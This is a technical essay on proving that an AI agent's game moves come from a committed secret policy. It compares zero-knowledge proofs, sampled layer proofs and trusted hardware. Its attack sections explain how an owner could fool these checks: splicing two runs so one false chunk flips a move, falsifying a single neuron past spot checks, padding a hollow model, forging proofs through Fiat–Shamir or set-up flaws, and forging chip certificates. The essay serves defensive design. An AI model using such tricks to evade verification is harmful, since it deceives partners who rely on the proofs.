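The owner could have the agent work in short windows. Each would begin with 256 tokens of notes from the previous window, and the agent would then write 768 more, ending with notes for the next. Writing 50,000 tokens would take 66 windows. One GPU could prove them in three batches, in about 11 minutes, for 56 cents. Since the whole text exists before proving starts, three GPUs could prove the batches at the same time and finish in under four minutes for the same price. With 66 GPUs, each proving one window, all the proofs would be ready in about a minute, for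 $3.20.

The partner would download 1.2 gigabytes and check 66 proofs. Checking would take about a minute if 24 threads each handled one proof at a time without slowing each other down. The partner would also compare the notes at the end of each window with those at the start of the next, so the owner couldn't replace them in between.

This agent forgets whatever it leaves out of its notes, and it will probably reason less well than one that remembers everything it has written. The owner has to commit to the forgetful version and use it to play.

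A longer window would avoid this, but proving time would rise faster than the window's length. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens would take about 7.6 minutes, but a single window of that length would take longer because each token in a standard language model depends on every earlier one. The window would contain about 49 times as many pairs of tokens as the same text cut into windows of 1,024. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes early results from a start-up, Attestable, whose prover has a window of about 16,000 tokens and also runs on one H100 with integer arithmetic. The agent would need only four windows of that size.

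Secrecy is a bigger problem than the price of the proofs. To check the 66 proofs, the partner has to read all 50,000 tokens, including the agent's guesses about the partner, the offers it considered and the lowest price it would have taken. Reasoning at this length reveals much of the agent's policy, however well the proof hides the weights. The owner would need a system that treats the reasoning as part of the witness. It would commit to the text of each window, prove that the committed model wrote it, and reveal only the final move. The chain of memory commitments described earlier has this form, but FlashProve's proofs treat the text as public, so the owner would have to extend them.

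Until such a system exists, the owner can use the split described earlier, in which the large model negotiates without proofs and a small committed network chooses C or D from a few verifiable facts. Proving that choice takes about 3 seconds. The partner learns nothing about the 50,000 tokens and doesn't need to, as long as only the small network's move counts. This arrangement suits a deal whose outcome depends on a few signed facts, such as the number of kept deals or the size of the order. If the right move depends on a judgement that only the large model can make, the arrangement is unsuitable because the owner could feed the small network whatever judgement produces the move the owner wants.

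## Cheaper evidence: sampled proofs and trusted hardware

If fully proving every move would take too much computation or time, the owner can offer weaker evidence. It can prove a random part of the computation, or run the policy on a chip that signs a statement of which code it ran. How much certainty the partner needs depends on what the owner would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

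### Proving a random few of the layers

*Seal, Then Sample* divides a language model's computation into chunks, about two for each of the model's repeated blocks, and proves only some of them. Once the owner has committed to the weights, each move takes five steps:

1. The agent runs the policy and records the values that pass from each chunk to the next.
2. It seals the record by sending the partner a commitment to the values at every boundary. Neighbouring chunks share one committed value, so the output of one is the input of the next.
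3. The partner sends a random number, which selects a few chunks.
4. The agent proves that the committed weights turn each selected chunk's sealed input into its sealed output. It always proves two further chunks, the one that reads the observation and the one that produces the move.
5. The partner works out the selection for itself, checks that the agent proved exactly those chunks, and compares the two end chunks with the observation and the move.

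The random number has to come after the seal. If a hash of the seal selected the chunks, the owner could falsify some values and keep trying until the selection missed them. On GPT-2, an attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and with three random chunks the owner needed only 1.35 attempts on average. In a two-player game, the partner can supply the number but must accept only one seal per move. An owner that dislikes the selection may stop responding, so the penalty for silence has to match the penalty for a failed proof.

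| Model | Chunks proved | Sealing and proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 5 of 27 | 28 s | 0.16 s | 0.9 MB |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 7 of 47 | 277 s | 1.7 s | 1.9 MB |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | all 47 | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 27 MB |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 5 of 163 | 1,259 s | 46 s | 4.6 MB |

The TinyLlama and Llama-2 tests covered at most eight tokens, and all the proofs ran on ordinary processors. The 70-billion-parameter model needed 13.5 hours just to compute its values in the prototype's integer arithmetic. FlashProve proves all of a 1,024-token text from a larger model in 58 seconds on a GPU, so sampling currently saves time only compared with a full proof from the same slow prover.

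As mentioned earlier, the prototype isn't zero-knowledge, so a cooperator would have to add masking before using it with a secret policy.

### How often a sample catches a changed move

Suppose the partner samples *s* of *M* chunks and *b* of them are false. The chance that the sample includes at least one false chunk is

> 1 − C(*M* − *b*, *s*) / C(*M*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For a single false chunk, this is simply *s*/*M*. The 70-billion-parameter test sampled 3 of 161 chunks, not counting the two at the ends, so it would catch one false chunk 1.9% of the time. With 20 samples the chance is 12.4%, and with eight false chunks it rises to 66%.

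A provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model makes almost every chunk false, so almost any sample exposes the swap. An owner that only wants to change a move needs just one false chunk. Suppose the signed record shows 34 kept deals, for which the policy plays C. The owner also runs the policy on an invented record of 3 deals, for which it plays D. It then seals the values from the genuine run for the first half of the chunks and the values from the invented run for the rest. The first and last chunks are both correct and the sealed move is D, because the only false chunk is the one where the two runs meet.

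Proving a random selection of whole moves defends against this trick in less time than proving sampled chunks of every move. On TinyLlama, sampling five chunks took 22% as long as a full proof and would catch a single false chunk 11.1% of the time. If the partner instead picks a random 11.1% of the moves after receiving them, and the owner proves those in full, the chance of detection is the same and proving takes half as long on average.

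*Seal, Then Sample* can also pack several requests into one proof. Twelve requests took 182 seconds together, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds separately. But they share one random selection, so the partner gets one chance to catch a cheat instead of twelve.

### Faster checks with narrower guarantees

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* replaces the proof system with spot checks on single neurons. The prover commits to the value of every neuron. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer, and the prover reveals its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes the neuron, picks one of its inputs at random, and repeats the check until it reaches the observation. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds, with 3.4 MB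 of data to send. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to compute a full proof.

These checks reliably distinguished the chat version of Llama-2 from its base model. They are much weaker against an owner that falsifies individual values. If one neuron's value is false in a layer of 4,096, a random path finds it with probability 1/4,096. A 50% chance of detection would take about 2,800 paths, or nearly 10 GB.

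A policy that chooses between C and D is open to a simple attack. The owner can falsify one neuron in the last hidden layer by enough to turn C into D, then compute the output correctly from there. In a layer of 64 neurons, a sampled path would miss the false one 63 times out of 64. The paper overlooks this attack when it argues that networks with only two possible outputs are safe against every kind of cheating because a cheat can only flip the answer.

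Every path also shows the partner some of the weights, so a cooperator would gradually give its policy away. The paper suggests proving the checks along the path in zero knowledge, and predicts that this would be faster than proving the whole network.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* starts from encrypted inference, in which a provider runs a model without seeing the user's prompt. The user hides three test tokens at random positions and compares their results with a list of correct results. Even one step of fine-tuning changed these results by at least 471 units, while ordinary rounding differences stayed below 11. Because a provider might process only some of the tokens, a second version also mixes a random signal into each non-test token and checks that the signal can be recovered from the output. With this version, one pass of a 7-billion-parameter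 model took 22 seconds.

The second version recovers the signal correctly about 99% of the time. If errors at different tokens were independent, an honest provider would fail on at least one token of a 128-token prompt 72% of the time, far too often for a partner to penalize each failure. The method also doesn't protect the secret a cooperator needs to keep, because it hides the prompt and assumes that the weights are public, whereas in a game both sides know the observation and the weights are secret. Whoever prepared the list of correct results would have to know the policy.

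### When a small chance of detection is enough

A weak check can still keep an owner honest if the penalty is large. Let *g* be what the owner gains by sending a move that its policy did not produce, *q* the chance that the partner detects it, and *F* the penalty. If the owner keeps its gain even when the partner detects the cheating, it can expect *g* − *qF* from cheating and nothing extra from honesty. Honesty therefore pays when

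> *qF* ≥ *g*.

Suppose the policy has 80 layers, the partner samples 4, and the owner has falsified one. Then *q* is 4/80, or 5%, and the penalty has to be at least 20 times the gain. In the deal between the two firms, sending D instead of C gains 2, so each firm would have to deposit 40. With a full proof of every move, a deposit of just over 2 would be enough.

A penalty of 40 also punishes honest mistakes heavily, because an agent that misses 1% of its deadlines would lose 0.40 per deal on average.

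The loss of future business can replace a deposit. If detection ends a relationship worth 2 per deal, *F* is 2 times the number of further deals the owner expects. At a 5% chance of detection, the owner stays honest only if it expects at least 20 more deals, whereas with full proofs one more is enough.

The condition fails when the owner can gain more from cheating on one move than the expected penalty, which is limited by what the owner can lose. Suppose a firm can gain 1,000 by cheating in its last deal and has 5,000 that a court or contract could take. At a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is only 250. A contract that names a penalty of 20,000 does not help, because the firm cannot pay it. The partner would have to sample at least 16 of the 80 layers to raise the expected penalty to 1,000. If nobody can collect anything from the firm, sampling does not deter it, however many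 layers the partner checks.

A full proof still protects the partner in that case, even without a penalty, if the partner can wait for it before acting. A sampled proof gives much weaker protection, since 95% of the false moves in this example would pass. The partner has an even chance of catching an owner that keeps cheating within about 14 false moves, but an owner that waits for the most valuable deal needs to cheat only once.

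### What a trusted chip vouches for

Trusted hardware covers every move. To use it with a hidden policy, the two players agree on a public program that loads the weights, checks them against the commitment *c*, runs the network on the observation and signs the move. The partner checks that the chip's certificate identifies this program. The weights stay inside the chip's protected area.

Unlike FlashProve, a trusted chip can certify a move that follows 50,000 tokens of private reasoning. The owner can also put its instructions and costs into the prompt without revealing them. But the owner can still restart the machine and try again. As with proofs, random policies therefore need the joint coin toss, and policies with memory need a public log. The certificate also doesn't show that the policy is cooperative.

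The slowdown from trusted hardware is small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% slowdown on Nvidia's H100, and less with larger batches and longer inputs. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), whose company, Confidential.ai, works in this field, found a slowdown of 1–3% with a careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. FlashProve adds at least 70 times the computation needed to run the model, which is roughly 900 times the overhead of an 8% slowdown.

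AI companies already use such hardware, mainly to keep customers' data from the company that runs the model. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere has added the hardware to a service for businesses and plans to publish the software so that auditors can inspect it. According to Miller, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing a similar service. The same certificates could show a partner which policy made a move.

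### Who holds the machine

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that a certificate identifies the code but not who has physical access to the computer. This matters a lot in a game, because an owner that runs its agent on its own machine has a motive to tamper with the agent and unlimited access to the machine.

In 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on these chips, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The first two worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek, while TEE.fail also affects the newest Intel and AMD products. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to authenticate its certificates. With that key, an owner could run "play D" on any computer and present a certificate for the agreed program.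 The researchers also passed off another computer's Nvidia certificate as their own. The partner cannot tell a forged certificate from a real one, so it has almost no chance of detecting the fraud, and a penalty has little effect.

Intel and AMD say their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes a similar exclusion from Nvidia's documentation for the H100. Intel has also said it cannot fix the memory encryption of existing chips with an update.

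Further attacks followed in 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged Intel certificates after one brief period of physical access to the machine, using a device with $159 of parts. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's protected machines that needs only control of the host's software. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a weakness in how users connect to protected machines. A user can check a genuine machine's certificate and then send data to a compromised one. The flaw affects Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp, among other systems.

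The practical remedy is to keep the machine in a data centre that neither player controls and have the operator sign a statement that it is there. The partner then has to trust the operator as well as the chip's maker. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* finds that Amazon and Microsoft sign such a statement in some form. Google signs one for a managed service, but not for its ordinary protected machines.

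Two players who don't want to rely on one operator can have several operators run the same deterministic policy. If at least one machine is honest, its move will differ from a false one and reveal the problem. But each additional machine that holds the weights is another place the policy could leak from.

### Hardware for every move, proofs for disputes

An owner can combine the two methods so that each compensates for the other's weaknesses. The protected machine signs the commitment, the observation, the move and the deal number, and the partner accepts the move immediately. If the partner disputes the move within a week, the owner must provide a full zero-knowledge proof or lose its deposit.

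The partner has no reason to dispute a C, since an undeserved C doesn't harm it. It can focus on the defections it doubts, which is much more effective than random sampling. Every disputed move gets a full check, so a deposit of just over 2 is again enough in the firms' deal. If the partner disputes 1% of moves and a proof costs 4.8 cents, the average cost is about 0.05 cents per move. The loser of the dispute can pay for the proof, which discourages frivolous complaints.

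Proofs on demand would deter most cheating even without the chip. The chip helps when the owner could gain more than its deposit by cheating, because the owner would also have to forge a certificate. The partner should still ask for the proof before acting on a decisive move.

The arrangement also limits what the partner sees, because with FlashProve the owner would reveal the agent's text only for disputed moves. But the protected machine has to run the integer version of the policy, and the text must still fit in FlashProve's window.

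The table compares the methods when an owner uses each one alone.

| | Full proofs | Sampled proofs | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy of the policy** | hides the weights, but FlashProve shows the text | the prototype may leak the weights | hides weights and text while the chip's protection holds |
| **Certainty** | a false move has a negligible chance of passing | one false layer passes 95% of the time with 4 of 80 sampled | high, but a forged certificate passes every time |
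| **Cost** | 0.8–4.8 cents per 1,024 tokens | 22% of a full proof for 11% detection on TinyLlama | 1–8% of the running cost when well configured |
| **Delay** | one to four minutes | 28 seconds to 21 minutes in the prototype | almost none |
| **What the partner must trust** | standard cryptography | the same, plus a penalty that someone can collect | the chip's maker, the machine's operator and the agreed program |

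## Attacks and audits: how an accepted proof can mislead

With a full proof, the verifier has a negligible chance of accepting a move that didn't come from the committed policy, but only under three conditions that the partner can't confirm by running the verifier. The proved statement has to mean what the partner thinks it means, the software has to check everything the mathematics requires, and the problems the cryptography relies on have to be as hard as cryptographers believe. Even then, a partner can learn the policy by watching its moves.

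### A large network that does the work of a small one

Gong and colleagues' Hollow-LLM attack shows that a partner can see every proof pass and still be wrong about the size of the model making the decisions. Suppose an owner announces that its policy is a language model with 12 layers, each 1,024 numbers wide. The owner commits to weights that make this network give exactly the same outputs as a much smaller one. Some layers pass their input on unchanged, and the extra width holds only copies of the same values. The owner then runs the small model to answer requests and uses the large one only to compute proofs.

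The proofs are sound, because the committed weights do produce those outputs in the declared architecture, but they don't show how much work the owner did. In the experiments, the small model had 6 layers and a width of 512. The table gives times as multiples of the small model's time.

| | Small model declared as large | Genuine large model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a prompt | 1× | 2.4× |
| Writing a reply | 1× | 3.1× |
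| Computing a proof | 4.81× | 4.74× |
| Checking a proof | 2.48× | 2.56× |
| Proof size | 88.3 KB | 88.3 KB |

The dishonest owner saves 58% of the time needed to read a prompt and 68% of the time needed to write a reply, but nothing on proofs. The attack therefore suits a company that answers millions of questions and proves few of the answers. A player that proves every move gains almost nothing, because at FlashProve's overhead of about 70 times, running the model is little more than 1% of the computation.

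The conference reviewers who accepted the paper also doubted the motive for exaggerating. They wrote that customers often judge a model by the quality of its answers, so they may notice a large exaggeration, while a small one may not save much.

In a game, an owner might exaggerate for a different reason. A partner might believe that large models handle unusual situations more sensibly, or that models of a certain type usually keep agreements. But the policy "play D" fits into any architecture, and an owner who declares the architecture of Llama 4 Maverick can fill it with weights that Meta never trained. Honest owners can also pad a policy, as described earlier, to hide how small it is. The declared size is therefore only an upper limit on the policy's actual size.

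Gong and colleagues consider several remedies. An owner could prove that its weight matrices aren't mostly zeros, but this would add a lot of work to each proof, and a cheat could look for other weights that pass the test and still do little. Auditors could send difficult prompts, switch off parts of the network to see whether the answers change, or reword questions and compare the answers. These tests make cheating riskier but don't rule it out. Trusted hardware could show which computation ran, but a cooperator who uses proofs is trying to avoid relying on such hardware.

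The attack works only if the partner has nothing to compare the secret weights with. If the owner claims to run a published model, it can prove that its commitment contains that model's weights, though its policy is then no longer secret. The network's size doesn't matter much to a partner deciding whether to cooperate, because a proof that the policy plays C in the relevant situations is equally good evidence whether or not the network is hollow.

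### Proofs of false statements

A flaw in the proof system itself is more dangerous, because the owner can then prove a move that its policy never made.

The Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes, has been proved secure only for an idealised, perfectly random hash function. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that the transform makes insecure with any real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked GKR, a standard protocol that uses sumcheck to work backwards through a computation, as many proofs for neural networks do. For every choice of hash function, they constructed a computation for which a cheating prover can get a false output accepted.

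They also showed that a cheat can rewrite any computation so that it still gives the right output on every input but lets the cheat prove a false output of its choice. Testing the rewritten version wouldn't expose the change. The attack requires the circuit to evaluate the same hash function that generates the challenges, which an ordinary neural network doesn't need to do. The players should therefore choose the architecture together and generate the circuit with standard software. They should never accept an owner's own circuit just because it behaves like the agreed one.

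A sound protocol can also fail because of a programming mistake. OpenVM is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly. One of its libraries checks pairings, the operation that verifies KZG commitments and many short proofs. To save work, the library accepts a helper value from the prover. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, report that the library didn't properly check whether this value belonged to the permitted set, so a dishonest prover could make any pairing equation appear true. Similarly, in the rounding example, an unchecked remainder could turn D into C.

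CVE-2026-46669, a flaw in this library, could have let the owner prove moves from a policy it had never committed to if a partner had relied on the library to check a KZG commitment. The flaw affected only programs that used the library, and OpenVM's own proof system was sound. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.6.0.

An AI auditor called zkao found the flaw after more than nine and a half hours of scanning, and human experts confirmed it. General-purpose AI models had examined the same code earlier and labelled several of their findings critical, but nobody could exploit any of those findings. Chaliasos and Pham suspect that the models struggled because two modules that are each secure can be insecure together. The owner of a policy can run such an auditor too. An owner who finds a flaw first and tells nobody can forge proofs until someone else finds the same flaw.

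An auditor can't tell from the code whether someone kept the secret from a trusted set-up. The zero-knowledge property requires that a simulator controlling the set-up can produce convincing proofs without a witness. Anyone who kept the secret can do the same, even for false statements. Nobody can tell these forgeries from genuine proofs, so the risk of losing a deposit doesn't deter the forger.

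A forged hardware certificate is as hard to detect as a proof forged with the set-up secret, but the partner can prevent the forged proof. It can take part in the set-up, as described earlier, or insist on a system without a set-up secret, such as FlashProve or the one in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*.

### Checking the checker

One defence against unsound protocols and code is formal verification, in which people state a theorem about a system in a formal language and a computer checks every step of the proof. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for writing and checking such proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

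Pogorelec describes two released verifiers. The C++ verifier is meant for everyday use. The Lean verifier is much slower, but comes with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The two agreed on every test proof. A partner could use the C++ verifier for routine deals and also run the Lean one before relying on a decisive move.

The developers warn that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code may not match. Someone still has to read the formal statements and compare them with the paper, and the developers provide an interactive tool to help.

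The prover also hasn't been formally verified, which matters more to the owner than to its partner. Soundness holds against every possible prover, so a mistake in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false move. But it can stop an honest agent from proving a true move, which could cost the owner its deposit. It can also reveal the policy, for example if the prover reuses random numbers meant to mask the weights. The theorem guarantees secrecy only if the owner's prover follows the protocol.

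Formal verification has found real errors. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a protocol that its designers had called perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that simulated proofs have exactly the same distribution as real ones. The formal check found a mistake that the designers had missed in 30 pages of mathematics. The two distributions were only extremely close, and only if the verifier followed the rules.

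But a computer can't check whether a theorem is the one people need. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a Lean proof depends heavily on the theorem's formulation, which often takes a human expert to check. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, examined the formal verification of SP1 Hypercube, another zero-knowledge virtual machine. Its developers had announced in October 2025 that they were verifying all of its core components. Gunton concluded that the work established strong properties for certain parts of the system, and described further gaps that had only recently been found.

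Formal proofs can also cover some properties of a system and not others. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent researcher's design for proving single replies from commercial language models, formally proves several parts of its soundness argument in 28 Lean files. But for one version of the system, the simulator needed to establish zero knowledge is still an open problem. A partner could rely on the soundness results before an owner could rely on that version to keep a policy secret.

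Lean can have bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two August 2026 reports about soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command checks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these, under close human supervision, and proved it consistent. A false theorem would now have to get past several independently written programs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) still recommends some tests before relying on Lean code written by AI.

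### When the mathematics weakens

Even a perfect implementation is only as secure as its assumptions about which problems are hard to solve. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) notes that the usual definitions of security already cover attackers who use AI, since they cover every efficient algorithm. It is still unclear whether the assumptions will remain credible as AI gets better at finding attacks.

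AI models have already found several weaknesses in cryptographic designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) set AI models 191 tasks based on published cryptographic designs. Two models independently found a way to recover the full secret key of SpoC, an encryption scheme. One of them also broke KINDI, another encryption scheme, exposing a mistake in its published security proof.

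Such mistakes are hard to find because nothing crashes when a written proof is wrong. *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Zhou, 2026) presents an AI system that looks for them and learns from human experts' judgements.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical flaws in some cryptography now used on the internet. They said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the algorithms or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely.

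The announcement therefore doesn't tell a player whether any particular commitment is safe. What the player can do is find out which assumption its own commitment depends on:

| Commitment | Why the owner can't switch policies |
|---|---|
| Salted SHA-256 hash | nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |
| Salted Poseidon hash | the same, but for a newer and less tested function |
| FlashProve's commitment to the weights | the same, for the hash function it uses |
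| Pedersen commitment | nobody can compute certain discrete logarithms, usually on an elliptic curve |
| KZG commitment | a related problem on elliptic curves is hard, and nobody kept the set-up secret |

If someone learned to compute discrete logarithms, Pedersen commitments would stop being binding, so the owner could cheat from then on. A stored commitment would still hide the policy, even from a rival with unlimited computing power, because for any policy, some salt gives the same commitment.

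An owner can move to a new kind of commitment by committing to its policy again and proving that the old and new commitments contain the same policy. It has to do this while the old commitment is still binding. Once the owner can open the old commitment to any policy, a proof that the two match no longer shows that the new one contains the original policy.

Besides replacing the commitment, the players would also need to replace any signatures on the observations that depend on elliptic curves. Otherwise, someone who could forge the public registry's signature could invent a record of 3 kept deals and correctly prove that the policy plays D on it. The post-quantum standards include replacement signature schemes. Trusted hardware has the same weakness, because a chip's certificate is also a digital signature.

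### What the moves give away

Zero knowledge limits only what the proof reveals, so a partner can still learn about the policy from its moves. Suppose a policy chooses its move by looking up the last two rounds in a secret table. Each player chooses C or D, so each round has four possible outcomes and the table has 16 entries. Each entry is either C or D, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible tables.

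Each move shows the partner one entry. If all 16 histories were equally likely in every round, the partner would see about 10 different entries in the first 16 rounds, and all 16 after 54 rounds on average. A longer memory slows this down:

| Rounds the policy remembers | Entries in the table | Average number of rounds to see them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 54 |
| 3 | 64 | 304 |
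| 5 | 1,024 | about 7,700 |

A partner who plans its moves can learn faster. Suppose the table contains the rule "play D only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds". Once the game is under way, only 10 of the 16 histories can occur, because the agent's own earlier moves follow the same rule. A partner can play every possible four-move sequence within 19 rounds, so by round 20 it has seen all ten entries.

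The partner can then exploit the rule by alternating D and C. The agent never sees two defections in a row, so it always cooperates. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner averages 4 per round instead of 3, and the agent averages 1.5.

The proofs make this easier. Without them, the partner couldn't be sure that an entry it saw in round 5 would still apply in round 50, because the owner might have changed the table. The commitment and the proofs remove that doubt, whether the partner plans to exploit the owner or cooperate with it.

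Randomized policies take longer to learn. If each of the 16 entries is a probability of playing C, the partner needs about 100 observations of an entry to estimate it with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. The whole table then takes about 1,600 rounds, even if the histories come up equally often.

A few hundred moves reveal very little about the individual weights of a neural network with 20,000 weights, since each choice between C and D carries at most one bit. But a rival can train its own network to imitate the recorded moves, then practise against the copy, without knowing the weights. If the architecture is public, the rival also knows what kind of network to train. FlashProve reveals the architecture. Song's design hides private instructions and reasoning but still shows the rough dimensions of some models.

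An agent's response times can reveal more about its policy than its moves do. Suppose an agent answers at once when a partner's record is clearly good or bad, but reasons for longer when the record is close to the secret threshold of 20 kept deals. A rival who sees slow answers at 19, 20 and 21 can guess the threshold without testing it. The time needed to compute a proof can also depend on the secret. Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson showed in 2020 that proving time in Zcash, a digital currency with private payments, varied with the hidden payment amount.

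An owner can prevent this by sending every move and proof after a fixed delay. Gong and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can also use delays to make a small model seem as slow as a large one.

Delays don't hide the moves themselves. The owner could switch to a new policy before a rival has learned the old one, but its honest partners would then also lose the evidence they had gathered. It is safer to choose a policy that a partner can't exploit even if it knows the rule. One such policy is to play C only when the partner's own proof has passed, as long as something holds the partner to the policy it proved.
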